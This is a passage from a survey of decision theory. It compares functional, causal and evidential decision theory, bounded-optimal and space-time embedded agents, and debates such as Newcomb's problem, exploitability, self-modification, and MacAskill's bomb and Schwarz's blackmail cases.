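In the twin dilemma, suppose that the other player runs the same function as the agent with probability s and otherwise tosses a coin. The two players then match with probability r = (1 + s)/2. For an FDT agent, cooperating is worth 2 × (1 + s)/2 = 1 + s, and defecting is worth 1 + (1 − s) = 2 − s. She cooperates when s is above 1/2, which means r is above 3/4, the same threshold as an EDT agent's. But if the players match 90% of the time only because a shared upbringing makes people with different algorithms act alike,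 the EDT agent cooperates and the FDT agent defects.

#### What an FDT agent does with an observation

FDT also differs from CDT in how the agent responds to what she sees. A CDT agent updates her beliefs and then considers changing her act. An FDT agent instead changes which output of her function she considers varying. If she sees y rather than x, she considers varying what the function returns for y rather than what it returns for x.

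Suppose that both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and that the predictor, who is right 99% of the time, fills the second box if he expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. The agent sees $1,000,000 in it. If her function returns "one box" on seeing a full box, she has a 99% chance of getting $1,000,000 and a 1% chance of finding the box empty and getting $1,000, for an expected $990,010. If the function returns "both boxes", she has a 1% chance of getting $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of getting $1,000, for an expected $11,000. So she takes only the full box and leaves $1,000 that she could safely pick up. Dai's updateless agent would also leave it, because both agents' outputs affect what they receive in worlds that their observations rule out.

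Many people think this verdict counts against FDT, and how to judge theories by such cases is a separate dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a formulation in which the agent chooses a whole policy instead of the output for one observation, though as far as they can tell, the difference matters only in some problems with several agents.

### Supposing that a function returns what it doesn't

The unsolved part of the procedure is in step 3. A decision function's output for given inputs is mathematically fixed, so supposing that it returns something else is like supposing that 6,288 + 1,048 is 7,337 instead of 7,336. Philosophers call a conditional that starts from an impossibility a counterpossible. An FDT agent needs to know which counterpossibles are true, or at least how likely they are.

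Yudkowsky and Soares would like an operation that takes any sentence of mathematics and returns what the agent would believe if that sentence were true. They don't know how to define one, so they assume that the agent already has a graph of what depends on her decision function. The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out how to infer the arrows in causal graphs from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no comparable method for logical dependence and call finding one perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

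If a twin's program differs from the agent's in a few lines, the agent cooperates if the graph has an arrow from her function to the twin's act, and defects if not. FDT has no method for checking whether the arrow belongs there.

Defenders of FDT regard the difficulty of reasoning from impossible suppositions as technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is impossible. An FDT agent needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change if her function had a different output. The comparison with mathematicians becomes less helpful once the agent has worked out what her function returns, because she is then supposing something she knows to be impossible, as the five-and-ten agent does.

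An agent might try to avoid imagining impossibilities by asking what would happen if she used a different function, f. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this because the predictor modelled d, the function she actually uses. To reach the right answer in Newcomb's problem, she must also imagine that everyone who predicted d did so as if d behaved like f, which is the kind of impossibility she was trying to avoid.

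#### Two ways to read "my decision algorithm"

In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek defends FDT against this problem, though he favours CDT. He points out that "the agent's decision algorithm" can name the particular function the agent uses or describe whatever function she happens to use. "This week's winning number" is ambiguous in the same way. If 7 wins, the phrase can mean the number 7, which couldn't have been 8, or whichever number wins, which could have been 8.

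If "my decision algorithm" is a description, then "if my decision algorithm had recommended one box" describes an ordinary possibility in which the agent had a different algorithm. This resembles Leong's proposal to compare consistent worlds in which the agent was a different kind of agent all along. Kocurek thinks the descriptive reading still yields the verdicts supporters of FDT want, and that it suits people better, since most of us don't know what algorithm we use.

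The descriptive reading seems to work for Newcomb's problem. If the agent had been different, the predictor would have studied a different agent and made a different forecast. With twins, whether the reading works depends on why they are alike. If one is a copy of the other, a different original would have produced a different copy. But Yudkowsky and Soares also want agents to count as linked when they arrived at the same function independently, as two species might on opposite sides of the universe. Giving one species a different algorithm would leave the other unchanged, so the descriptive reading seems to remove the reason to cooperate here.

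The descriptive reading also doesn't help an agent who is certain that she would still be using her current function whatever it returned. Kocurek thinks few people are this certain. A person might become so after years of therapy or a series of brain scans, and a decision theorist might be so convinced of a theory that she was sure she would follow it regardless. Such certainty is more plausible for artificial agents that can read their own source code, the agents that originally motivated FDT.

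#### Probabilities for the impossible

Agents of that sort need real counterpossibles, and Schwarz has objected that these don't fit with probability theory. An agent that supposes both A and not-A must give each probability 1, but the probabilities of a sentence and its negation must add up to 1.

Kocurek answers that the objection confuses two meanings of "not". A logician might deny that every sentence is either true or false. A theorist can still use standard probability theory to describe how confident the logician is in "A or not A", without assuming that the logician's "not" means the same as the theorist's. Likewise, an agent who supposes something impossible can be understood as reinterpreting her own symbols so that the impossible sentence is true. She then works out what else would be true by evaluating other sentences under the same interpretation.

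This keeps the probabilities coherent but allows a vast number of readings. Kocurek says that only reasonable readings count, that what is reasonable depends on the context, and that the problem therefore remains. In Newcomb's problem, the agent must exclude readings on which her own function returns "one box" while the same function in the predictor's model returns "both boxes". It isn't clear what would exclude them except a prior belief that the prediction should change with the act. Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares, who developed FDT further in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), also accept that FDT needs a better theory of counterpossibles.

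Kocurek adds that artificial agents might learn from experience which graphs earn the most utility in typical situations. Designers who relied on this would judge a graph by how well programs that use it perform, so they would in effect be choosing among programs.

### The best program for a given machine

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian choose among programs for a more practical reason, which is that thinking takes time. They begin with an agent function f, which assigns an act to everything the agent might have perceived so far, much as a policy does. A perfectly rational agent has the best such function for some class of environments E, each of which has a probability:

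f* = arg max V(f, E), over all agent functions f

V is the expected utility of what happens when the agent behaves as f prescribes. But there may be no way to build such an agent. In tournament chess, the best function gives the best move before the clock runs out. A program that searched every line of play to the end would eventually find that move, but it could take 10⁵⁰ times too long and would lose on time.

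Russell and Subramanian therefore fix the machine, M, and look for the best program that runs on it:

l* = arg max V(l, M, E), over all programs l that run on M

A bounded-optimal agent runs the program with the best expected results of all the programs its machine can run. For example, a computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power of 67 million programs. Only a small fraction of them play legal chess, but at least one has the best expected results under tournament conditions. The machine can certainly run that program, although nobody knows which one it is.

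The statistician I. J. Good had suggested a different remedy, in which the agent chooses the best way to deliberate about each decision, taking into account the time deliberation takes. But finding the best way to deliberate also takes time, and is often harder than the original decision. If a designer chooses the agent's program once, the agent doesn't have to do this extra work.

#### How computing costs count

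In the simplest model, a program is a list of rules that the machine runs in order. When time runs out, the agent acts on the best recommendation it has so far. Russell and Subramanian give an example with three rules:

| Rule | Expected reward | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 2 seconds |
| B | 0.5 | 5 seconds |
| C | 0.7 | 7 seconds |

If the deadline is known to be at six seconds, the best program is B alone, and at eight seconds it is C alone. If the deadline is instead equally likely to fall at any moment in the first ten seconds, C finishes in time only 30% of the time, so it is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A program that runs A and then B has A's answer between the second and seventh seconds and B's answer after that, so it is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. No other list is worth more, even though this program has no chance of finding the best answer.

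Proving that a program is the best one for a machine is rarely possible, so Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard. A program meets it if, in sufficiently complex environments, it would do at least as well on a machine faster by a fixed factor as any other program does on the original machine. In their model of a mail-sorting machine, a single program running at four times the speed sorted more letters, and more accurately, than the programs tailored to each arrival rate.

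#### What bounded optimality leaves open

Sanmay Das, who thinks bounded optimality is the right goal for agent design, identifies two gaps. The definition requires a set of problems that the agent can expect to face, and it isn't obvious how to choose them. Even when the problems are given, finding the best program is usually intractable, and that computation now falls to the designer rather than the agent.

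The standard of success is also the designer's. Russell and Subramanian place the utility function outside the agent, whose program need not represent it. The best program might follow CDT or EDT, or be a table of responses. Learning that it should have had the best program does not help an agent that is already running decide what to do next.

A bounded-optimal program can still do worse than another program in a particular case. If the deadline comes at six seconds, the program that runs A and then B has only A's answer, while B alone would have finished. Like an updateless agent's policy, a bounded-optimal program is the best choice for someone who doesn't yet know which case will arise.

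Newcomb's problem shows another limit of bounded optimality. In the formal model, the environment responds only to the agent's acts, not to its program. The closed box is therefore equally likely to contain the money whatever program the designer installs, so the best program takes both boxes. For the same reason, it defects against a twin in the prisoner's dilemma. A bounded-optimal agent runs on a real computer with limited speed, but like Alexei, it is still outside its world.

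### When the world runs the program

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) place the agent inside its environment in two stages. First, they let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code and memory, while an unlimited outside computer still runs the code. Then they remove the outside computer, so the environment runs the code too.

At that point there is no longer any need for separate acts and observations. Let π₁ be the agent's initial program and πₜ be whatever is in the agent's part of the world at time t. The best agent is

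π* = arg max V(π₁), over all programs π₁ of at most l bits

V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)], summed over all πₜ

Here ρ is the probability of the next state given the history, u is the utility of a history, and γₜ is the weight given to time t. The limit l is the number of bits the programmers are prepared to write. The definition needs no limit on computing time, because the world determines how much the agent can compute.

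Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the state of their neighbours. The initial program is a pattern in a small square of cells. If utility is 1 for every step at which part of the pattern, its "heart", survives, the best initial pattern may have to detect and avoid gliders, which are moving patterns that might destroy the heart. Everything the pattern does, including thinking, consists of cells changing state. The pattern may drift from its original square, and the boundary between agent and environment may disappear.

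Whatever the agent's computing does to the world now counts in judging the agent. The agent can improve the hardware it runs on, and other things can damage that hardware. The bounded-optimality model, which assumes a fixed machine, doesn't cover these effects.

#### Predictors that read the program

Because the program is part of the world, a predictor can examine it. Suppose he reads the finished program and then fills the closed box if he expects it to take only that box. A program that takes one box is worth 990,000 and one that takes both is worth 11,000. Even a designer who follows CDT would write the one-boxing program, because her program causes the prediction. If the twin gets a copy of the program, the designer would also write one that cooperates, as long as the copying is reliable enough for r to exceed 3/4.

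If the predictor filled the box by predicting the designer, before anyone wrote the program, the designer faces Newcomb's problem herself. A causal designer would hold the contents of the box fixed and write a program that takes both boxes. The conditional probability ρ, read literally, treats the choice of program as evidence about the rest of the world, which favours a program that takes one box. The disagreement about which act to choose therefore recurs earlier, as a disagreement about which program to write.

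Letting the world respond to programs also means that no agent can do well in every environment. Orseau and Ring point out that for every agent, there is an environment that never rewards that agent and always rewards all the others.

#### Who makes the choice

Orseau and Ring conclude that only those who define the initial program make a genuine choice. Everything the agent does later results from the environment's computations on the bits they wrote. But the programmers are part of the environment too, so their choice also results from its earlier states. They face the same difficulty as Emmy, because they write only one program, and the value of the others depends on what one supposes would have happened if they had written them.

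The definition also doesn't specify how an agent should reason about itself. It assigns a value to each program and selects the one with the highest value, which may or may not reason about itself, depending on what works best in its environment. This is a coherent standard for comparing programs from outside, but it doesn't explain how to write the best one.

*New paper* (2014), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on an agent that can modify itself and sees its future versions as ordinary parts of the environment. In one model based on formal logic, a naively designed agent's reasoning can lead it to put off an important task forever. For example, it might leave the task to tomorrow's version of itself because it trusts that version to do it, and tomorrow's version might reason the same way.

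### The verdicts side by side

The table below uses the 99% predictor and a twin whose act matches the agent's with probability r. The payoffs in the twin dilemma are 2, 0, 3 and 1. The last row assumes that the predictor reads the finished program and that the twin runs a copy of it.

| Choice set | What stays fixed | Newcomb's problem | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts, judged by their effects (CDT) | Everything the act doesn't cause, including the prediction and the twin's act | Both boxes | Defect |
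| Acts, judged as evidence (EDT) | How likely each prediction, and each act by the twin, is given one's own act | One box | Cooperate if r > 3/4 |
| Outputs of the decision function (FDT) | Everything that doesn't depend on the function | One box | Cooperate if r > 3/4 because of a shared function |
| Programs for a given machine (bounded optimality) | The machine and the probability of each environment | Both boxes | Defect |
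| Initial programs that the world runs (space-time embedding) | How the world develops from any given initial program | One box | Cooperate if r > 3/4 |

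## How can one tell which notion of optimality is better?

The choice sets in that table lead to different verdicts even when the arithmetic is correct, so a theorist needs a further test to choose between them. The usual tests are whether agents who follow a theory end up better off in fair problems, whether a clever opponent can take their money, and whether they would keep the theory if they could replace it.

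### Who ends up richer?

People who take one box in Newcomb's problem usually end up far richer than people who take both. One-boxers therefore ask two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so smart. Philosophers call this the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, after a 1981 paper by David Lewis, a two-boxer.

Suppose 100 people of each kind play, and the predictor is right about 99 of them in each group.

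| | Closed box is full | Closed box is empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 one-boxers | 99 get $1,000,000 | 1 gets nothing | $990,000 |
| 100 two-boxers | 1 gets $1,001,000 | 99 get $1,000 | $11,000 |

One-boxers get $979,000 more than two-boxers on average, but only because their closed box is full far more often. Among agents whose closed boxes have the same contents, two-boxers get $1,000 more.

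James Joyce replies on behalf of CDT that the two groups had different opportunities. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) summarise his view as being that the causal agent makes the best of its situation and the evidential agent doesn't. Adam Bales (2018) and Ian Wells (2019) defend CDT similarly. On this view, comparing the averages is like judging two card players by their winnings when the dealer gave one of them better cards. A one-boxer can answer that the dealer chose the cards based on how each person plays.

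One-boxers hold fixed how the predictor fills the boxes and let the contents vary with the kind of person choosing. Two-boxers hold the contents fixed and compare people within a column of the table. These are the counterfactual rules the two sides started with, so the table can't decide between them.

Even someone who accepts the argument has reason to doubt that it supports EDT. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, concludes that evidential agents' riches don't vindicate their theory, because their success doesn't generalise. For example, if both boxes are transparent, an EDT agent who sees the million takes both. A good predictor therefore nearly always leaves the second box empty for her, as he does for a CDT agent.

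Greene wants theorists to look for decision theories and measure how well they work under idealised conditions. According to *Newcomb's Problem*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of the volume containing his essay, most of the other contributors think that rationality applies first to choices, while Greene and Chrisoula Andreou explore the view that it applies first to dispositions to choose. This difference affects how one reads the table, because a player's disposition existed before the predictor filled the box and could influence what he put there, but her choice came afterwards.

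Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, makes a similar point about the claim that FDT agents do better than others. If both boxes are transparent, taking both pays $1,000 more whatever the agent sees, so CDT agents do better than FDT agents facing the same boxes. FDT agents may do better over a lifetime because people who know how they decide will offer them better choices. Schwarz prefers to judge a theory by how well it does across a wide range of problems, however they arose. By that measure, selfish CDT agents generally beat selfish FDT agents, though he admits he can't prove it is the right one.

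### Fair problems

A useful comparison of decision theories has to leave out problems that punish agents for following a particular theory. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) imagines a world in which people burn followers of FDT at the stake. Nobody there should want to follow FDT, but the same could happen to followers of any theory, so this failure doesn't count against FDT.

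Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the problem at hand. This excludes the stake example, since the crowd there responds to which theory a person follows, whatever she does. They intend the definition to include Newcomb's problem, because the predictor responds only to what the agent will do. They claim that FDT appears to do better than CDT and EDT in fair problems, but they define fairness only informally.

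Schwarz objects that "depends" is as ambiguous here as "if" was in the formula for expected utility. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do best. If it means causal dependence, CDT's supporters can say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the payoff depends partly on what is in the closed box, which the agent can't control. If it refers to what would follow from a different output of the agent's decision function, FDT does best, but only people who already favour FDT have much reason to read it that way.

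*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) shows how to build, for any decision theory X, a problem that X handles badly. An agent knows the full setup and may take one of two boxes but not both. The transparent box contains $1,000. The opaque box contains $2,000 if X forbids taking it and nothing if X permits it.

- If X permits only the transparent box, its followers get $1,000, and anyone who takes the opaque box gets $2,000.
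- If X permits only the opaque box, its followers get nothing, and anyone who takes the transparent box gets $1,000.
- If X permits both, the opaque box is empty. A follower of X may end up with nothing, while a theory that insists on the transparent box guarantees $1,000.

So whatever X is, followers of some other theory do at least as well and can do better. Whoever sets up the boxes only has to work out which choice follows from X. Unlike the crowd at the stake, they don't need to know which theory the agent follows, and they don't have to predict the agent's choice. A follower of X who took the wrong box by mistake would be paid the same as anyone else who took it. Every agent faces boxes with the same contents, so Joyce's reply about different opportunities doesn't apply.

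One could object that followers of different theories still don't face the same problem. Skalse distinguishes three senses of "same": the situations are physically alike, they look alike to the agents in them, or the agents have the same beliefs when they choose. Agents who know which theories they follow can have different beliefs even in front of identical boxes, because they assign different probabilities to what the opaque box contains given what they do. Requiring identical beliefs would remove the counterexample, but it would also remove many comparisons in Newcomb's problem, since an EDT agent and a CDT agent who know their own theories can each predict their own choice and infer what is in the opaque box.

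Another response is that X is right to recommend the transparent box, because its followers would get nothing if it recommended the opaque one. But a follower of a rival theory who takes the $2,000 surely isn't making a mistake. The right choice would then depend on which theory the agent follows, which is an odd thing for a theory of right choice to imply.

Demski, in a comment on MacAskill's critique, suggests avoiding the need to define fairness by working with single-player games drawn as trees. Each branch is a chance event of known probability or a move by the player, and each path through the tree has a payoff. Such a tree cannot represent an unfair problem, because the payoffs depend only on chance and the player's moves. The best policy is the one with the highest expected payoff from the start of the tree. This definition is precise, but it makes updateless choice optimal because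 it scores policies from the start. A causal theorist would instead score each move from the point where the player makes it.

### A purchase that loses money

A CDT agent in Newcomb's problem ends up with less than a one-boxer but never gives money away. It expects the closed box to be empty, so it wouldn't pay more than $1,000 to play. Oesterheld and Conitzer wanted a case in which a CDT agent could keep all its money but chooses to lose some.

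A seller offers two boxes, B₁ and B₂, at $1 each. The buyer may buy one of them or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy, and both of them think her predictions are right 75% of the time. The buyer has no way of choosing at random that she can't foresee.

Whichever box he buys, it contains money only if she was wrong about him. On average he therefore gets

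0.25 × 3 − 1 = −0.25

dollars. An EDT agent sees this and buys nothing.

A CDT agent uses the probabilities he had before choosing. Let p₀ be the probability that the seller predicted he would buy nothing, p₁ that she predicted B₁, and p₂ that she predicted B₂. B₁ contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and B₂ with probability p₀ + p₁. Together these come to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. The buyer therefore expects that box to be worth at least

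0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.50

dollars after he pays for it, and he buys it. As soon as he has done so, he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

The seller doesn't need to predict very well. If she is right with probability 1/2 + ε, she can profit by putting any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) in the boxes instead of $3. For example, if she is right 55% of the time and uses $2.10, the buyer expects to gain at least 5 cents but loses 5.5 cents on average. People are often at least this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors against humans. By October 2020 it had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost.

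A second version turns the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer can't bind himself on Monday to refuse the boxes on Tuesday. If he follows CDT, he knows he will buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays the 20 cents. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

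CDT's supporters are used to agents whose preferences change over time. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent would pay to commit herself to taking one box before the predictor examines her, but not afterward, because her commitment could no longer affect what he does. But the seller made her prediction on Sunday, so no comparable event happens between Monday and Tuesday. The buyer wants different things on the two days only because he treats his present choice differently from his future one.

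#### Ratification and indecision

One reply is that the buyer shouldn't rely on the beliefs he had before he started to deliberate. Ratificationists say that an agent should choose an option only if CDT still favours it once the agent is sure of choosing it. Taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem passes this test, but no option in the seller's case does. If the buyer is sure he will buy B₁, he thinks B₂ is at least 75% likely to contain money, so B₂ looks better than B₁ by at least $1.50. If he is sure he will buy nothing, both boxes look worth buying.

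If the buyer chooses between the boxes by tossing a coin that the seller can't predict, he gains 50 cents on average, and tossing the coin is the only option that passes the test. But the seller may be able to predict that he will toss a coin, even if she can't predict how it will land. If she leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts a toss, a buyer who is sure that he will toss the coin would rather buy nothing, and again no option passes.

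In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz gives a related reply. He thinks a choice must maximise expected utility by the beliefs the agent holds when making it, after deliberation has changed them. As the buyer leans towards B₁, B₂ starts to look better, and vice versa, so he should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer expects a profit. He then has no reason to pay 20 cents on Monday, and he does better than an EDT agent.

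If the seller can foresee the buyer's deliberation, the buyer never settles on a choice. Schwarz finds it intuitive that buying nothing is better than buying a box, but he could also understand the view that rationality neither permits nor forbids any of the options. On either view, CDT no longer recommends the losing purchase, but the second view gives a predictable buyer no advice. This lack of advice is a serious gap if the buyer is a deterministic computer program and the seller has its source code, because the seller can then predict it perfectly.

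Oesterheld and Conitzer consider other changes to CDT. Under one, the buyer follows on Tuesday whatever policy he would have committed to on Monday. He would then refuse to pay the 20 cents, because buying nothing is better than paying, but he could still buy a losing box, since the seller made her prediction before Monday. The rule also depends on trivial details. If an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her brain on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday, then she takes one box under the rule because she had a decision to make before the scan.

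A more promising change gives the buyer several sets of probabilities, including one on which B₁ is probably empty and one on which B₂ probably is. If he judges each option by the set that makes it look worst, he buys nothing. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that pays $1,000 more on every set. A causal agent who dislikes risk might also decline to gamble. In *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon defends this kind of reply to the Frustrater, a similar problem with a safe third option, but accepts that it can't solve every problem for CDT.

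#### Paying to swap

In the same post, Schwarz discusses a case of Gallow's in which deliberating longer doesn't help. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C. She may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one, where A comes after C. A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box he expects her to end up with, $100 in the box after it, and a debt of $100 in the box before it.

Suppose she takes A. If she expects to swap it for B, then A probably contains the debt and B contains nothing, so swapping gains $100 − $60 = $40. If she expects to keep A, then A probably contains nothing and B contains $100, so swapping again gains $40. Under CDT she should therefore swap, whatever she expects to do and whichever box she took. She ends up paying $60 for an empty box. An EDT agent keeps the first box and breaks even.

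Gallow compares the agent at different times to separate people who each act reasonably but together ruin a common resource. Schwarz doubts the comparison, because the agent makes both choices with the same aim, to maximise her total winnings. He thinks the case is closer to Newcomb's problem. The predictor in effect puts a debt in the first box of every CDT agent and nothing in the first box of every EDT agent, which favours the EDT agents from the start. Joyce gives the same reply to the success argument.

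#### Taking money from EDT agents

EDT agents can also lose money to a predictor. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an agent that would lose $150 million if a scandal broke at a company it has invested in. The agent thinks a scandal is 0.4% likely. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts perfectly whether the agent would pay him $100 million on request. He asks for the money only if either there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. He explains all this when he asks.

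For an EDT agent that receives the request, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so it expects to lose $100 million by paying and $150 million by refusing. It pays. Agents that pay lose, in millions, an average of

0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2

Agents that refuse lose 0.004 × 150 = 0.6 million on average. Paying never affects whether there is a scandal.

So exploitability doesn't simply favour EDT over CDT. Anyone who uses this test also has to assume that what a predictor can do to an agent bears on whether each of its choices is rational. A causal theorist may instead say that the agent is unfortunate to be predictable, and that no choice it makes now will change that.

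### Would the agent keep its own rule?

An agent that can modify itself can choose how it will make later decisions. Soares and Fallenstein consider a CDT agent that will soon be copied and then play the Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy. If it remains a CDT agent, both will defect and it will get a payoff of 1. If it first changes itself into an agent that cooperates with its copy, the copy will inherit the change and it will get 2. By CDT's own standard, the agent should therefore make this change and stop using CDT.

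Once the copy exists, CDT gives the opposite advice. The agent has the same preferences as before, but a change to itself can no longer cause a change in the copy. It therefore expects to lose by becoming cooperative, even if the copy has the same opportunity and will reason in the same way.

In general, a CDT agent that can rewrite itself at a certain time will adopt a rule that takes account of the predictions and copies that the rewrite can still affect. It has no reason to do so for predictions based on what it was like before the rewrite. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that rewrote itself today would take one box if the predictor examined it tomorrow, but both boxes if the predictor had examined it yesterday.

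Soares and Fallenstein show how someone could exploit this. A researcher obtains an agent's original source code. He has a virus that would cost him and the agent at least $150 million each unless the agent paid him $100 million. He will release it only if he is confident that the agent would pay. Before he decides, the agent can rewrite itself so that it would refuse. If it would do so, he can see that in the original code and won't release the virus.

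A CDT agent doesn't take the chance to rewrite itself. The researcher is studying old code that the agent can no longer affect, so if he is going to release the virus, the agent would rather pay $100 million than lose $150 million. If the agent is certain that he expects it to pay, it would even give up $49 million to avoid being rewritten.

EDT agents also want to replace their rule in some cases. In the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, an EDT agent who hasn't yet looked inside would pay to commit herself not to take both, because her commitment would be evidence that the second box was full. Demski argues that CDT and EDT agents would both choose to switch to FDT for many later problems, whereas FDT agents would choose to keep FDT.

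MacAskill replies that this confuses the question of which act is right with the question of what procedure a person should use to decide. A utilitarian can think that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing and still recommend simple rules such as keeping promises, because people who try to calculate everything do worse. Similarly, a causal theorist can judge acts, characters and rules separately by their effects. She can say that defecting is the right act in a Prisoner's Dilemma and also that people should be cooperators if others can tell what they are like.

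The best procedure also depends on the world. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that any parent would be pleased to learn that their daughter followed FDT. MacAskill would want to know more about what she would face, and he expects that the best procedure for any real person would be a set of rough rules resembling none of the three theories. A more recent critic, in *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, says that decision theory isn't about dispositions or how to program an AI. A commenter there objects that this wins the argument by definition.

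Demski accepts that acts and procedures differ but doesn't think the distinction answers his objection. He thinks the best procedures should follow the best policies, which should take the best acts, and CDT and EDT can't satisfy this when they rank another procedure above themselves. Someone who thinks a good rule can produce a wrong act has no reason to accept his premise.

Self-endorsement is also easy to achieve. The rule "never replace this rule, and otherwise take the first option alphabetically" would endorse itself in every case. FDT's endorsement of itself also relies on FDT's own account of what would be different if the agent decided differently, so it need not persuade a CDT supporter.

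### The bomb in the box

MacAskill gives a case in which FDT's advice looks much worse than anything CDT or EDT recommends. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of the agent, predicted that she would take the right box, and therefore put the bomb in the left one. Such predictions fail only once in a trillion trillion times. The predictor left a note explaining all this. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction.

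CDT and EDT both say to pay the $100. FDT says to take the left box. If the agent's decision function returned "left", the simulation would almost certainly have returned "left" too, and the predictor wouldn't have put a bomb there. Agents disposed to take the right box always lose $100. Those disposed to take the left box lose nothing unless the predictor makes a mistake, which happens with probability 10⁻²⁴. If L is the dollar value of avoiding a painful death, the second disposition is better whenever

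10⁻²⁴ × L < 100

which is true for any L below 10²⁶ dollars.

MacAskill thinks any plausible theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent who is certain of each option's payoff should choose the option with the highest one. The agent can see the bomb, so FDT violates the principle. Under the same principle, an agent facing counterfactual mugging should keep her $100.

Demski answers that the agent is like a gambler who took a bet at excellent odds and lost. He thinks an agent should be judged by how she does across everything that could have happened when the problem was set up. Under the problem's stated odds, nearly every left-taker never sees a bomb and keeps her $100. A critic can reply that, unlike a gambler who has already placed her bet, the agent can still choose the other box.

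MacAskill tests Demski's standard with a choice of sandwiches. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. If her earlier expectation determines what she should choose, she should choose avocado, which is absurd. Demski replies that she should choose among policies, and that "take whichever I turn out to like" is better than "take avocado" even by her earlier beliefs. The sandwich case therefore doesn't distinguish his view from MacAskill's, but the bomb case does, because what the agent would do on seeing the bomb affects whether it is there.

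One commenter on the critique points out that the right choice depends on what the simulated agent saw. If she saw no bomb, she would take the left box for free, so the predictor would have put a bomb there only by mistake. The real agent should then take the right box even under the updateless theory, because doing so when she sees a bomb doesn't affect the prediction. If the simulated agent did see a bomb, the real agent can't tell which of the two she is. Under the updateless theory, she should then take the left box to benefit whichever of them is real. A person who cares only about herself could reason that taking the left box doesn't matter if she is the simulation and kills her if she isn't, so she should pay the $100 for the right box. The commenter thinks this makes the theory hard to apply to people, whose values are partly selfish in this way.

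#### When is it the same algorithm?

MacAskill also argues that FDT often fails to recommend one-boxing, although that recommendation was meant to be part of its appeal. For example, a predictor may rely only on the fact that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. He doesn't run anything like the agent's algorithm, so FDT seems to treat his success as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes. FDT's advice must also switch at some point in a series of cases where a simple physical cause gradually becomes more like a predictor, even though neighboring cases barely differ.

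Worse, there may be no fact about whether two systems run the same algorithm. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means what it means here, the calculator computes the negative of each sum, but if it means the opposite there, the calculator does the same arithmetic as ours in a different notation. The physical device is the same either way, so whether it runs the same algorithm as ours seems to depend on how we read its display.

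Demski is willing to take both boxes against some weak predictors. For others, he suggests that there may be a deeper link. For example, perhaps a tenth of Scots grew up with the same fairy tale, which shaped how they decide, so if one of them decided differently, the rest would too. He doesn't think sudden switches are peculiar to FDT, since under any theory that maximises expected value, the best choice changes when one option goes from slightly worse to slightly better. He agrees that FDT needs an account of when two systems run the same computation, and adds that we may need one anyway to say which physical systems have minds.

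#### Blackmail and children

Schwarz thinks that FDT's advice is absurd even in cases less dramatic than one involving a bomb. Suppose a blackmailer will ruin you unless you pay $1, and you are certain that nothing like this will happen again. Under FDT, you shouldn't pay, because people who wouldn't pay rarely face blackmail. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail isn't one of your options. He concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

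In Schwarz's other example, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that they would make him miserable, but he would rather live miserably than not exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, he probably wouldn't exist, so FDT tells him to have them. He ends up much worse off than a CDT agent in his position, who could stay childless without affecting whether he had been born. In the discussion of *A reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory*, one commenter answers that refusing blackmail and having the children both win if one adds up the value of every outcome weighted by its probability. That sum includes outcomes in which the man was never born, and Schwarz thinks someone who already exists should leave them out.

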